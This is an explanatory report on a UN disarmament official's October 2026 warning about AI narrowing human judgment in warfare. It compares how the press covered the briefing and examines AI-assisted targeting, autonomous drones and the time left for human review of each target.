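# The UNIDIR director's October 2026 warning that AI is crowding out human decisions in war

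## What Robin Geiss said at UN Headquarters on 20 October 2026

On Tuesday 20 October 2026, Robin Geiss, the director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), told journalists at UN Headquarters in New York that artificial intelligence was "on track to crowding out human decision-making" in warfare. He also announced new work by UNIDIR's Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, which had opened in June (UNIDIR, *A new home for AI governance*, 2026). The centre was starting several projects that week, including a forum on military AI due to open on Thursday.

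The briefing took place during the annual October meeting of the General Assembly's First Committee in New York, where all member states discuss disarmament and international security. Research institutes travel there each year to present their work to diplomats. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute co-organised three side events during the 2026 session (SIPRI, 2026). Delegates were already thinking about AI, since many national leaders had spoken about its risks at the Assembly's high-level meeting in September.

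Three accounts preserve most of what Geiss said. None is a transcript, and all three mix Geiss's words with their writers' summaries. UN News, the UN's own news service, published a story the same day, which the website Global Issues reposted as *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026). Edith Lederer of the Associated Press wrote the second, which ABC News ran as *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). The third is a Spanish text credited to the UN's information service, which the Colombian station Radio Santa Fe published as *La ONU alerta sobre el riesgo de una guerra dirigida por máquinas* (2026). The accounts overlap, but each has sentences that the others lack.

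### UNIDIR and its director

UNIDIR, which has its seat in Geneva, describes itself as a ["voluntarily funded, autonomous institute within the United Nations"], in UNIDIR's own phrase.

The institute is part of the UN but runs its own research, and it depends on voluntary contributions from governments and other donors. According to Geiss, the new centre has received funding from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, the five major nuclear powers. These rival governments evidently find the institute acceptable as a host, and the warning concerns their own armed forces.

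UNIDIR has no authority over any of them. It can study a problem, bring officials and companies together, train people and draft guidance, but it cannot ban a weapon, inspect an arsenal or oblige a state to sign anything. Its *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026), written for companies that build military AI, is a "voluntary guideline", which a company may ignore without penalty. The institute's publications do not settle UN policy either. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a UNIDIR study of the screens and controls through which people operate such weapons, carries the usual notice that the views are the author's and not necessarily those of the UN or of UNIDIR. Geiss's remarks at Headquarters carry more weight than a single researcher's views because he is the director, but they are not binding.

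Geiss is a German lawyer whose career has centred on international humanitarian law, the rules of armed conflict, including the duties to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm. According to his UNIDIR biography, he was a legal adviser to the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes that law and visits prisoners of war, and represented it at the UN Human Rights Council. He later held the Swiss Chair of International Humanitarian Law at the Geneva Academy and directed the Glasgow Centre for International Law and Security, where he was a professor. Secretary-General António Guterres appointed him director of UNIDIR, and he took office in April 2021.

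### Weapons that choose and software that advises

An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. For example, soldiers might launch a small drone over a road with instructions to strike any armoured vehicle it recognises. They choose the road, the hour and the type of target, but not the individual vehicle. States have never agreed on an official definition. Global Issues' *‘Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant’* (2025), another UN News text, gives the common working description: weapons, such as advanced drones, that select targets and apply force without human instruction.

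A *decision-support system* is software that analyses data and proposes targets or courses of action, leaving the formal decision to a person. Such a system might go through a week of drone video and intercepted calls and give an officer a ranked list of buildings that the enemy seems to be using. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025), a Swedish organisation that studies catastrophic risks, describes these systems similarly and reports that several countries already use them in military operations.

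*Human control* means people's ability to understand, direct, limit and stop a use of force. The soldiers in the first example would have a good deal of it if they knew how the drone recognised a vehicle, confined it to one stretch of road for twenty minutes and could call it back. They would have much less if it roamed a whole province for a day with no radio link. Almost every government endorses the principle. Stop Killer Robots' *Convergences in state positions on human control* (2023) recounts that more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states adopted the Belén Communiqué in February 2023. The communiqué called it "paramount to maintain meaningful human control" in order to prevent the further dehumanisation of war and to keep individuals accountable and states responsible. States disagree about how much time, information or power to intervene an operator must have, and those reasons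 do not settle the question.

Most definitions of an autonomous weapon require a system both to select a target and to apply force to it without a person stepping in. Software that only proposes targets falls outside these definitions because an officer decides whether to strike. Suppose a program lists 100 buildings and an officer approves all of them in an hour, an average of 36 seconds each. Formally, a person chose all 100 targets, and no autonomous weapon was used. A drone that finds and attacks a single tank on its own on an empty road does meet the definition, although the soldiers who launched it may have thought much harder about that strike than the officer did about any one building.

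If an army removed the officer and sent the list straight to armed drones, the same software would become part of an autonomous weapon system, with no change to its code. SIPRI (2025) concluded that governments can borrow from the debate on autonomous weapons for decision-support systems, especially on oversight, legal compliance and accountability, but that the software also raises problems that debate has largely overlooked. The institute recommended that states consider whether decision-support systems need their own international process. Geiss's warning covers both kinds of system. According to Radio Santa Fe's summary, he sees the danger partly in fully autonomous killer robots and partly in a change already under way across military operations.

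### The warning and its wording

UN News took its headline from a phrase it attributes to Geiss, who it says warned that AI was increasingly "on track to crowding out human decision-making". The word "increasingly" is the writer's, and the quoted phrase does not appear in the Associated Press report or in the Spanish text. The opening sentence of the UN News story summarises the warning, in its own words, as one about a rapidly shrinking role for human judgment. The Associated Press quotes Geiss as saying that "the margin for human judgment is increasingly narrow, including in the nuclear domain". The wording "crowding out human judgment" therefore combines two separate remarks.

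The two remarks also describe different changes. Human decision-making is crowded out when a machine decides something that a person used to decide. The margin for judgment can narrow even while people still make every decision, if they have less time for each or know less about how their options were produced. The officer with 100 buildings is in that position. With "on track", Geiss was describing where things are heading, and he did not claim that machines had already displaced commanders.

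Geiss put the moral issue as a question: "Are we going to let machines target and kill human beings?" It was a prepared line; by August the centre's page on UNIDIR's site already carried a nearly identical question under his name, with "humans" in place of "human beings". In the Spanish version, he introduces it by saying that machine-led warfare is drawing ever closer. UN News then refers to a "moral red line", but there it is paraphrasing the Secretary-General. The expression comes from a joint appeal by Guterres and the president of the ICRC, which a spokesperson read out in Geneva on 25 August. According to UN Geneva (2026), they defined the line as "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines".

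UN News paraphrases Geiss as saying that AI is taking on more responsibility in intelligence analysis, target identification, drone operations and cyberattacks. The Associated Press adds early warning and reconnaissance. These activities differ widely. Intelligence analysis and target identification are mostly work for decision-support systems. A drone may use AI only to hold its course when the enemy jams its signal, or it may use AI to choose what to hit, and only the second use makes it an autonomous weapon. Software that organises a cyberattack may never control a physical weapon. That militaries use AI in these ways is the least disputable part of what Geiss said, but the list doesn't show how much of the decision-making has moved to machines.

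Only the Spanish text quotes Geiss directly on the speed of decisions. In translation, he said that decision cycles are getting shorter right now and are approaching the speed of machines. A decision cycle is the loop of noticing something, working out what it is, choosing a response and acting. UN News paraphrases him as saying that, as a result, less time passes between identifying a target and striking it, and forces can engage an unprecedented number of targets in a day. In the three accounts, Geiss gives no figures and names no army, war or software. His claim about speed is therefore a well-placed official's judgment, and testing it would require measurements from other sources.

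Geiss's remark about **less room for judgment, "including in the nuclear domain"**, is the best attested of the quotations, because the English sentence in the Associated Press report and the Spanish one in the UN text match closely. It is also the easiest to read too much into. Geiss did not say in any of these accounts that a state had given AI the power to launch nuclear weapons. In an earlier lecture at Tsinghua University in Beijing, he listed keeping AI out of nuclear command and control (the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which a state decides on and carries out nuclear use) among the principles on which countries broadly agree, as Carol Yang reported in *‘Machine warfare is coming’* for the *South China Morning Post*. The two statements are compatible. A president can keep sole authority over a launch and still have less room to judge if software has already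 sorted the warning data or if conventional fighting moves so fast that little time remains.

**Error and escalation.** UN News paraphrases Geiss as calling many of the new systems opaque and warning that they raise the risk of error, miscalculation and unintended escalation. An operator who cannot see why a program has marked a truck as a missile launcher has trouble telling whether the program is right. If it is wrong and forces act on the result, the other side cannot know that the attack began as a software error and may respond as if it were deliberate. Speed makes both problems worse because it leaves less time to check the truck or telephone the other capital. The Global Challenges Foundation makes a similar argument and adds two other triggers, hacking and circumstances that a system cannot handle. In the published accounts, Geiss cited no case in which an opaque system had set off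 an escalation.

Geiss traced part of the problem to the companies that make the systems. He told reporters that their choices in design and development "determine whether AI-enabled military capabilities are ultimately reliable, predictable" and able to operate within international law. If so, an officer's control over a strike depends partly on choices that engineers made years earlier, which the officer may know nothing about.

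**Access for armed groups.** UN News paraphrased Geiss as saying that easier tools will let non-State actors mount ever more sophisticated operations. The Associated Press paraphrased him as saying that armed groups already use AI for operational planning, execution and logistics, and the Spanish text attributes that finding to existing research. Both can be true, since a group may use a chatbot to plan a supply route today and acquire more dangerous abilities later. None of the accounts reports him saying that armed groups possess autonomous weapons.

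Geiss held out some hope for regulation. He called competition between major powers a serious obstacle, but said that worry about AI was "already transcending geopolitical blocs", and pointed to an American proposal in September for a channel through which Washington and Beijing could warn each other of AI incidents. He also said that Guterres's calls for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons were gaining support. Lederer, who was reporting for the Associated Press, found him vague about what the new forum would do.

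### How close control is to slipping

Geiss declined to estimate how close the world is to machines acting outside human control. He said this was difficult to assess and that the uncertainty itself "is the issue we're trying to resolve here". The Associated Press quotes him as saying that, because AI is entering so many separate activities, "it's quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control".

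The hedge fits the mechanism he described. An army gives up no control when it adopts software to sort drone footage, and the same can be said when it adds a program to rank targets, and later another to match each target with an aircraft and a bomb. Each purchase leaves a person in charge of the final step. Yet by the end that person may be approving proposals at a pace set by the software, with no time to examine them. This loss of control can't be traced to any single purchase, and a definition limited to weapons that attack without human action would not cover it.

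The admission also makes one of his proposals harder to carry out. According to Yang, Geiss had suggested in Beijing a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds that scientists would define. For a fully autonomous weapon, scientists could at least start from a visible event, the removal of the last human approval. They would have a harder task with decision support, because they would have to determine how little time or understanding makes an approval meaningless, and according to Geiss, nobody can yet say where that point is.

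## How news media in several countries reported it

In the eleven days after the briefing, reports of it appeared in the United States, Canada, Portugal, Colombia, Italy and Germany. Nearly all of their wording comes from the Associated Press (AP), an American agency that supplies stories to media around the world, or from UN News, which published a story in English and apparently one in Spanish.

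### Tracing the reports to their sources

Credits and bylines show where most of the stories came from. The ABC News story is by Edith Lederer of the AP, and the Global Issues and Radio Santa Fe texts came from the UN. Noovo Info, a French-Canadian site, credits the AP's French service for *Une nouvelle initiative de l'ONU contre les utilisations militaires de l'IA* (2026), which follows the English story paragraph by paragraph.

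Observador's *Nova iniciativa da ONU visa abordar usos militares da IA* (2026) is credited to Lusa, Portugal's national news agency, and does not mention the AP in its headline or introduction. But the headline is almost a word-for-word translation of the AP's, and the line beneath it is the AP's quotation about the narrowing margin for human judgment. Lusa probably translated Lederer's AP story, though it could have sent its own reporter to the briefing.

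In Germany, the finance site FinanzNachrichten carried an English-language item from the financial news agency dpa-AFX. The item has the same headline and opening as the UN News story, and a Washington dateline, although Geiss spoke in New York.

In *Onu, l'intelligenza artificiale avanza negli arsenali*, written for the Italian site Blitz Quotidiano on 31 October, Pace (2026) named no source text, but the wording points to the Spanish UN text. According to that text, a small number of states and private companies now shape technologies that could affect the security of the whole planet, while the traditional machinery of arms control has not adapted. Pace has the same sentence in Italian, with "shape" changed to "are developing". The English UN News story has no similar sentence. Pace also wrote that UNIDIR would organise a forum, nine days after the forum was due to open, as one would expect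 if Pace was reworking an older text.

Pace may not have used the Spanish version. Some of that version's vocabulary is odd in Spanish but normal in French, such as *encuadrar* for bringing something under rules (French *encadrer*). Both the Colombian and the Italian reports could therefore come from a French UN story, though the resemblance is only a hint.

| Outlet | Country | Headline, in English | Where the wording comes from |
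|---|---|---|---|
| Global Issues | Repost of UN News | AI on track to 'crowd out' human decision-making in warfare | UN News, English |
| FinanzNachrichten | Germany | The same | UN News, English, through dpa-AFX |
| Radio Santa Fe | Colombia | UN warns of the risk of a war led by machines and fully autonomous killers: AI | UN text in Spanish |
| Pace, Blitz Quotidiano | Italy | UN, artificial intelligence advances in arsenals: "War waged by machines is approaching" | The Spanish UN text or a close relative |
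| ABC News | United States | New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI | AP |
| Noovo Info | Canada | A new UN initiative against the military uses of AI | AP, in French |
| Observador | Portugal | New UN initiative aims to address military uses of AI | Probably AP, through Lusa |

One search in German and two in Chinese found no report of the briefing in those languages, and searches in English found none from an Indian outlet. So few searches could easily have missed a short news item, and they did not cover Arabic, Russian or Hindi. Chinese interest in Geiss predates the briefing, as Yang had covered the lecture at Tsinghua University for Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post* in July. The number of reports is a poor measure of attention, because many news sites publish agency stories with little or no editing.

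### The warning first, or the initiative first

UN News opened by describing AI as already in wide use on the battlefield and human judgment as shrinking rapidly, followed by Geiss's question about machines killing people. It covered the new projects at the end, under a heading about a multilateral response. Lederer's AP report opened with the launch of the initiative and introduced the warning in the third paragraph. Much further down, Lederer wrote that Geiss "was vague on exactly what the initiative will do".

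Both openings are fair to a briefing that contained a warning and an announcement, but they leave different impressions. Someone who read only UN News would learn of an alarming trend and an orderly three-part response to it, while an AP reader would learn that the UN was starting a forum whose purpose UNIDIR's director had not made clear. UN News, which is part of the same organisation as UNIDIR, includes no comparable doubt about the forum in its English story.

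The Spanish text also opens with the warning, but it is blunter than the English one about the limits of the response. It says the guidance for companies will be voluntary, and it ends by describing the week's initiatives as an attempt to bring positions closer without imposing new obligations. Two writers for the UN's news service heard or read the same remarks and wrote stories with different degrees of scepticism, so the difference between the UN and AP coverage is partly a difference between individual writers.

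The accounts disagree on two points of fact. UN News presents the industry guidelines, the shared vocabulary and the work on armed groups as the three areas on which the forum will focus. The AP report and the Spanish text describe the guidelines and the work on armed groups as separate projects launched alongside the forum. The Spanish text also describes the vocabulary as a separate project, with its own launch date. Only the Spanish text names partners: Switzerland and Pakistan for the forum, and Austria for the work on armed groups. Its more specific account is probably correct, and UN News seems to have combined several projects into one.

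The outlets also differ on the sense in which the forum is a first. UN News reports Geiss as saying it is the first and only one of its kind within the UN system, while the AP calls it the first international forum for key players to tackle the issue. The narrower claim is safer, because the Netherlands hosted an international summit on responsible military AI outside the UN in 2023, with companies and academics attending.

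The AP report also ties Geiss's remarks to a broader fear. Its first sentence refers to a threat that the technology "could pose to humanity", which covers much more than targeting software. In the ABC News copy, the words "early warning systems" link to an AP story about cameras that detect wildfires. Geiss was talking about military uses of AI, so he more likely meant the radars and satellites that states use to watch for an attack. A reader who followed the link could miss the possible nuclear implications of his remark.

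Noovo's French translation of the AP report shifted the emphasis again. Its headline described the UN as acting "against" the military uses of AI, while the AP used "tackle", which can mean either to deal with or to oppose. Noovo's wording misdescribes the institute, which was about to consult arms companies on how to build such systems responsibly, as the article explains. The remark that nobody can easily tell how close machines are to acting outside human control comes fourth in the AP report, but Noovo's editors placed it directly below the headline.

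Other changes in the French version went the opposite way. Noovo turned the AP's "dire concerns" into major ones, and it paraphrased a phrase the AP had quoted from Geiss about bringing together people from every sector and all over the world. These changes don't alter the substance much, and Noovo kept the sentence about Geiss's vagueness. In Portugal, Observador put the warning, a quotation about human judgment and the nuclear domain, directly under a headline about the initiative.

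Some outlets also changed the source of the warning. UN News attributes it to the head of the UN's "independent disarmament research institute", while the Colombian headline and Pace's article attribute it to the United Nations as a whole. Pace also puts a sentence about the risks of opaque systems in quotation marks and attributes it to "the UN", although in the Spanish text that sentence is the writer's own narration. UNIDIR's publications do not set UN policy, so a reader of Pace's Italian version could easily mistake the director's assessment, combined with a news writer's summary, for an official UN position.

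### From a question to a forecast

The most serious change of meaning is also in Pace's article. Pace quotes Geiss as saying that war waged by machines is getting closer, then adds, outside the quotation marks, that we are not far from using fully autonomous robots able to target and kill human beings. Because "Robin Geiss said" applies to the whole sentence, an Italian reader would reasonably attribute both claims to Geiss.

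Pace's sentence combines three neighbouring passages in the Spanish text. It keeps the quotation that machine-led war is drawing ever closer. The killing of human beings comes from the question whether we are going to let machines select and kill them. The fully autonomous robots come from the writer's explanation that, for Geiss, the danger does not lie only in the arrival of such killer robots. Pace's sentence joins these parts with "we are not far from", a phrase that has no counterpart in the Spanish text or in the UN News story.

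Asking whether *we* will let machines kill treats the outcome as open and puts the responsibility on governments, which could still refuse. The Italian report instead has Geiss forecasting that such robots are not far off, which someone could accept while believing that no government's decision would make a difference. If no such robots appeared for ten years, a reader of that report might conclude that Geiss had been wrong, though no other account has him making this prediction.

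The forecast also fits badly with the AP report, in which Geiss declined to estimate how close the world is to machines acting outside human control. His caution about timing there makes it unlikely that he confidently said "not far", although the two subjects differ, since an army could deploy autonomous weapons and still control them closely.

Another change in the same article softens the warning instead. In the Spanish text, Geiss says that decision cycles are already getting shorter and the margin for human judgment is narrowing. Pace has him warning that faster decision-making *risks* leaving less room for judgment. The article therefore presents what Geiss said was already happening as a possibility, while making the killer robots he had asked about seem almost inevitable. For an Italian reader, this would nearly reverse the warning by shifting the emphasis from officers who are already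 approving a machine's proposals to future robots.

Pace was working at some distance from the event, and nothing suggests an intention to mislead. Journalists often turn part of a quotation into indirect speech to save space. A question is hard to shorten this way because all they can report is that someone asked it.

### The killers in the Colombian headline

The headline on Radio Santa Fe's site has a similar fault, but the article corrects it. The headline reports a warning about a war led by machines and about "asesinos totalmente autónomos", or fully autonomous killers. The article mentions these killers only to say that the danger is not confined to them, then discusses AI's role in almost every stage of military operations. It is unclear whether the station or the UN's Spanish service wrote the headline.

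The Spanish-language headline omits the qualification "not only". It also uses *asesinos* alone, while the text has *robots asesinos*, the usual Spanish term for killer robots. Without the noun, *asesinos* can also mean murderers, which makes the headline more lurid than anything Geiss is reported to have said.

The article also treats AI's role in analysis and target identification as a danger, but people who saw only the headline would have no reason to think of decision-support software. They might assume that a ban on autonomous weapons would address the whole warning.

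### Which words to rely on

Repetition makes some of Geiss's remarks look better attested than they are. The phrase about crowding out human decision-making appears on an English-language website and in a headline on a German finance site, but both took it from the same UN News story. The remark about human judgment in the nuclear domain is better attested, because the AP and the Spanish UN text both quote it, and the rest of their material differs enough in selection and order that neither looks like a copy of the other. The French and Portuguese versions of the AP quotation brought it to more readers but are not independent evidence that he said it.

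Both UN texts include the question about killing, but the wording differs slightly. In English, Geiss asks about letting machines "target and kill", while the Spanish uses *seleccionar* (to select) instead of "target". Most definitions of an autonomous weapon use "select", so the Spanish question seems to be about such weapons alone. "Target" is broader and could also describe a program that marks a person for attack but leaves the strike to a pilot. The English wording is the better guide because the Spanish is almost certainly a translation, and the centre's website already had a nearly identical question in English.

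The remark about decisions approaching machine speed also has a translation problem. Geiss was probably speaking English, so any English version of the Spanish quotation is likely a translation of a translation. The gist is safe to use, but the exact wording is less reliable. The Italian forecast about autonomous robots has no support outside Pace's article and should not be attributed to Geiss.

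The AP report and the Spanish UN text are the best two to read if time is short. Together they include the nuclear remark twice, Geiss's uncertainty about losing control, the point about speed and the most precise account of the projects. Neither contains the phrase "crowding out". The UN usually webcasts press briefings at Headquarters, so the phrase could probably be checked against a recording.

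## How AI shortens the time between finding a target and striking it

The best public evidence on Geiss's claim that military decisions are approaching the speed of machines comes from Operation Epic Fury, the US air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. American planners relied on the Maven Smart System, decision-support software from Palantir. The system grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that began in 2017 with software for sorting drone video. Harper reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) that the system had more than 100,000 users by September 2026.

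### The targeting cycle step by step

The targeting cycle, which soldiers also call the kill chain, consists of finding and identifying a target, approving the strike, carrying it out and assessing the result. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes how a US headquarters divides up the planning. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools. A specialist called a weaponeer matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences. Other staff turn the result into a war plan and then into orders for individual units, and each hand-over between staff takes time.

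Suppose a possible target is a truck-mounted missile launcher parked under trees. The cycle starts with collecting data from satellites, drones, radars and radio intercepts. Maven takes in these feeds, many of them in incompatible formats, and makes them available in one place. The version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Maven replaces the work of gathering data, which used to take up about 97 per cent of analysts' time, according to Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven.

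The next step is detection. Computer-vision models scan images and video and draw a yellow box around anything that resembles a vehicle or a launcher. An analyst then confirms or rejects the label instead of watching hours of footage. Much of this work does not replace human analysts, because armies never had enough of them to do it. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images. The models also make mistakes. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how soldiers noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and had the developers improve it.

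The software then combines sources, so that a radar return, an intercepted call and a drone image from the same clearing appear on one map. Analysts once compared printouts from separate terminals. Maven nominates and ranks targets from these combined records. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that users can ask for lists by type, such as missile batteries or senior commanders, and have the system order them by strategic importance. This speeds up the intelligence staff's work, but it also moves a judgment into the software, since someone has to define "importance" before a program can sort by it.

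To match the launcher with a weapon, Maven takes in the positions of aircraft and other forces and compares their distance, fuel and time to strike. It then ranks the options, which is the weaponeer's job and part of the planners'.

Estimating civilian harm is the least documented step. In principle, software could use the no-strike list, data on where civilians are and the weapon's blast radius to estimate likely casualties for the lawyer and the commander to weigh. CSIS reports that Maven shows civilian populations on the same interface, but the CSIS explainer doesn't describe any such calculation. Any estimate would depend on the accuracy of the underlying data. If the database lists a school as a barracks, the expected number of civilian casualties will be far too low.

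The software sends the proposed strike and its supporting data up the chain of command for approval, which speeds up the paperwork around the decision. Officially, it replaces no one at this stage, because US policy requires people to select all targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that humans would always decide what to shoot and when, DefenseScoop reported.

The user can then order the strike from the same screen, so staff don't have to copy target data into another system. Bombing from aircraft is still slower, since the US military plans its routine air sorties on a 72-hour cycle. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University thinks AI could shorten that cycle, but found that the main obstacle was data kept in individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

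Finally, the system takes in damage reports and can produce a new target list within minutes, according to Klare. If the launcher survived, it goes back on the list and the cycle restarts.

AI shortens this sequence mostly by making it faster to search for, copy and hand over information. An officer can't read evidence much faster than before, so as the other steps get shorter, human review takes up a growing share of the total time and becomes the obvious step to shorten next.

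### What Maven did in Iran

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a sworn court declaration that AI had helped US forces use over 2,000 munitions on 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. The often-repeated figure of 1,000 a day therefore describes the start of the campaign, not its usual pace.

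These figures count strikes, but it is harder to say how many of them Maven made possible. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed. But Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that Cooper described the assault as nearly double the scale of the "shock and awe" bombing of Iraq in 2003. If US forces managed about half as much 23 years earlier, before Maven existed, the software can hardly account for a tenfold rise in bombing, though it may well account for a large rise in the number of targets a given staff can process.

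The first day's strikes also provide little evidence of how fast Maven finds targets. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, by Mark Cancian and Chris Park, explains that American forces were working from a long-standing Central Command target list. After the tenth day, the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. Aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest, and the supply of new targets probably slowed once the old list ran out, because staff had to identify and validate each one. Developing a new target therefore seems to have taken appreciable time even with Maven.

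Stanley (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee in May that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled the 13,000 strikes and shortened targeting timelines. Stanley's office runs Maven, so it was assessing its own programme. In April, the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how the system was performing in Iran, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

The best-known claim about staffing comes from Army exercises, not from Iran. Probasco, who interviewed soldiers and contractors and watched one exercise, wrote that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven and roughly 20 people, had matched the most efficient targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. The corps developed the system during these exercises, in which units fired at practice targets and no real enemy was hiding or jamming. Probasco deliberately left out operational details, so outsiders cannot check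 in what sense the corps matched the earlier cell.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, went further, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw. He said that preparing 1,000 targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003, and that one person did the equivalent in two weeks in 2026. That would reduce the working hours by a factor of at least 650, though Sankar's company sells the product. That one person would have a little over eight minutes for each target if they worked ten hours every day.

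It is also unclear how much the newest AI contributed. CSIS reports that Anthropic's Claude had powered Maven's language-model functions, but in a declaration quoted by Asia Times, Stanley credits a government version of Elon Musk's Grok model with enabling the 2,000 strikes. Defense One notes that the parts of Maven that combine data and assess damage are older than these models.

The worst known error of the campaign came on its first day, when a US missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed about 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base. It was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, but American intelligence records were apparently never updated. Defense One infers that Maven let targeting move faster than people could validate it. Officials told *The New York Times* that new technology was an unlikely cause and blamed human error.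 Klare considers AI's role unclear.

The mistake came from a record that had been wrong for about a decade, and outdated records can mislead a slow process too. Recent satellite pictures might have revealed the school, but checking every entry on a list of 1,000 takes many hours of work, and a headquarters that intends to strike them all in a day has to do it beforehand. Working at that speed may have removed the last chance to catch the mistake.

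### Drones that finish the attack alone

In Ukraine, software replaces the pilot at the end of some drone attacks for a different reason, which is that jamming can cut the radio link. A pilot usually flies a small attack drone by radio, watching video from its camera. Jammers are often placed near the vehicles and positions they protect, so the link tends to fail just before impact. To get around this, the pilot marks a target such as a tank on the screen while the link still works. The software then follows that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers the drone into it.

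In this version a person has still chosen the target, but the pilot can no longer call off the attack. If an ambulance pulls up beside the tank after the link fails, nobody can stop the strike. The UN Secretary-General's 2025 report on military AI lists drones that guide their own final approach under jamming as a documented use. UNRIC, a UN information office, adds that this improves accuracy but shifts critical judgments away from operators.

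A further software change would turn such a drone into an autonomous weapon. After losing contact, it could search an area and pick out anything that looks like a tank or a soldier, rather than follow the tank the pilot marked. In *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*, Gault (2026) writes that Russian drones in Ukraine are already selecting which people to kill, citing an August investigation by *The New York Times*.

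How common this has become is much less certain. In mid-November, AFP reported in *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (Gulf News, 2026) that autonomous weapons were not yet in widespread use, although analysts had noted that Russia had deployed them in Ukraine and the United States in Iran. The article gives no numbers. Drones can steer themselves to a target, but the share of attacks in which the software also chose the target is not well established. Wreckage alone may not reveal this, since the same drone could have struck a target chosen by a person or by software.

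When jamming cuts a remote pilot's signal, faster office software doesn't help. Jamming therefore gives armies a reason to remove the human link even when there is plenty of time to decide.

### From recommending to acting

Sixteen days after Geiss's briefing, UNIDIR published *Agentic AI and International Security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), a study of systems that could combine both developments. It examines the capabilities of agentic AI, its risks to international peace and security, and ways to govern it. A year earlier, UNIDIR's *From intelligence to agency* (2025) had defined agentic AI as AI that pursues objectives and acts on its own to achieve them, instead of only analysing information. Such agents act without a person's instruction at every step.

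With a system that only recommends, an officer looking for the launcher sees a possible detection, asks for another drone pass, compares the pictures, checks the no-strike list and picks a weapon. With an agent, the officer might type one instruction to find the launchers in this valley and prepare strikes. The agent could redirect the drone, reject two candidates, check the list, reserve an aircraft and draft the order. The officer would still approve the strike, so the system would still count as decision support. But that approval would cover five or six choices that people used to make separately, and the officer might never learn which candidates the agent rejected or why.

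Errors also build up along a chain. If each of five steps is right 98 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent and nobody catches them, the whole chain is right only about 90 per cent of the time. A person who checks each step can stop a mistake before the next step builds on it. Much of the time saving comes from removing the pauses for these checks.

The Pentagon wants this kind of system. Its January 2026 AI strategy includes a project to use agents in battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (Defense One, 2026). Palantir already offers a tool for building agents inside Maven. In an example the company gave in March, an agent received drone detections but only recommended next steps. These descriptions don't show that agents carried out whole sequences of targeting work in Iran.

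Government cybersecurity agencies are more cautious. Six of them, from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, advised organisations to use AI agents mainly for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. That advice would weigh against using agents to prepare an air strike, which is both high-risk and sensitive.

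### How many minutes each target gets

When software proposes targets faster, people have less time to review each one. In a hypothetical headquarters, twenty reviewers each work ten hours a day, for a total of 12,000 minutes. If the software proposes 1,000 targets that day and one person reviews each, every target gets 12 minutes. If it proposes 5,000, every target gets 2.4 minutes.

| Proposed targets in a day | Reviewers | Minutes for each target |
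|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 12 |
| 5,000 | 20 | 2.4 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 12 |

The highest number is plausible. Rudaw, citing *The Washington Post*, reports that Maven processes 5,000 targets a day with language models, up from fewer than 100 before AI. The 400 in the first row is close to the actual pace of strikes on Iran after the tenth day.

Two of the rows show ways an army can give its reviewers more time without changing the software. It can add 80 reviewers, which restores the 12 minutes and still needs only a twentieth of the staff of the 2003 targeting cell. Or it can keep its 20 reviewers and consider no more than 1,000 proposals a day. An army that does neither has chosen to use the time it saved for more strikes or a smaller staff.

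Real reviews vary more than this. A radar station in the desert may need two minutes and an apartment block several hours, and staff may have vetted a target months before the war. More reviewers won't help if they all consult the same outdated map. Still, the US Army's goals are closer to the lower rows of the table. Probasco reports that its leaders hope units will be able to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose and which to dismiss. If a cell of 20 people shared that work equally, each decision would get 72 seconds.

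### The military case for speed

Commanders have serious reasons to want a shorter cycle. A launcher hidden under trees may fire and drive off within minutes, so even a perfect analysis is useless if it arrives an hour later. Slow processing also wastes information. General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that in fighting terrorism his forces left much of the information they had gathered unused because they had too few analysts. Some of it could presumably have helped protect civilians as well as find enemies.

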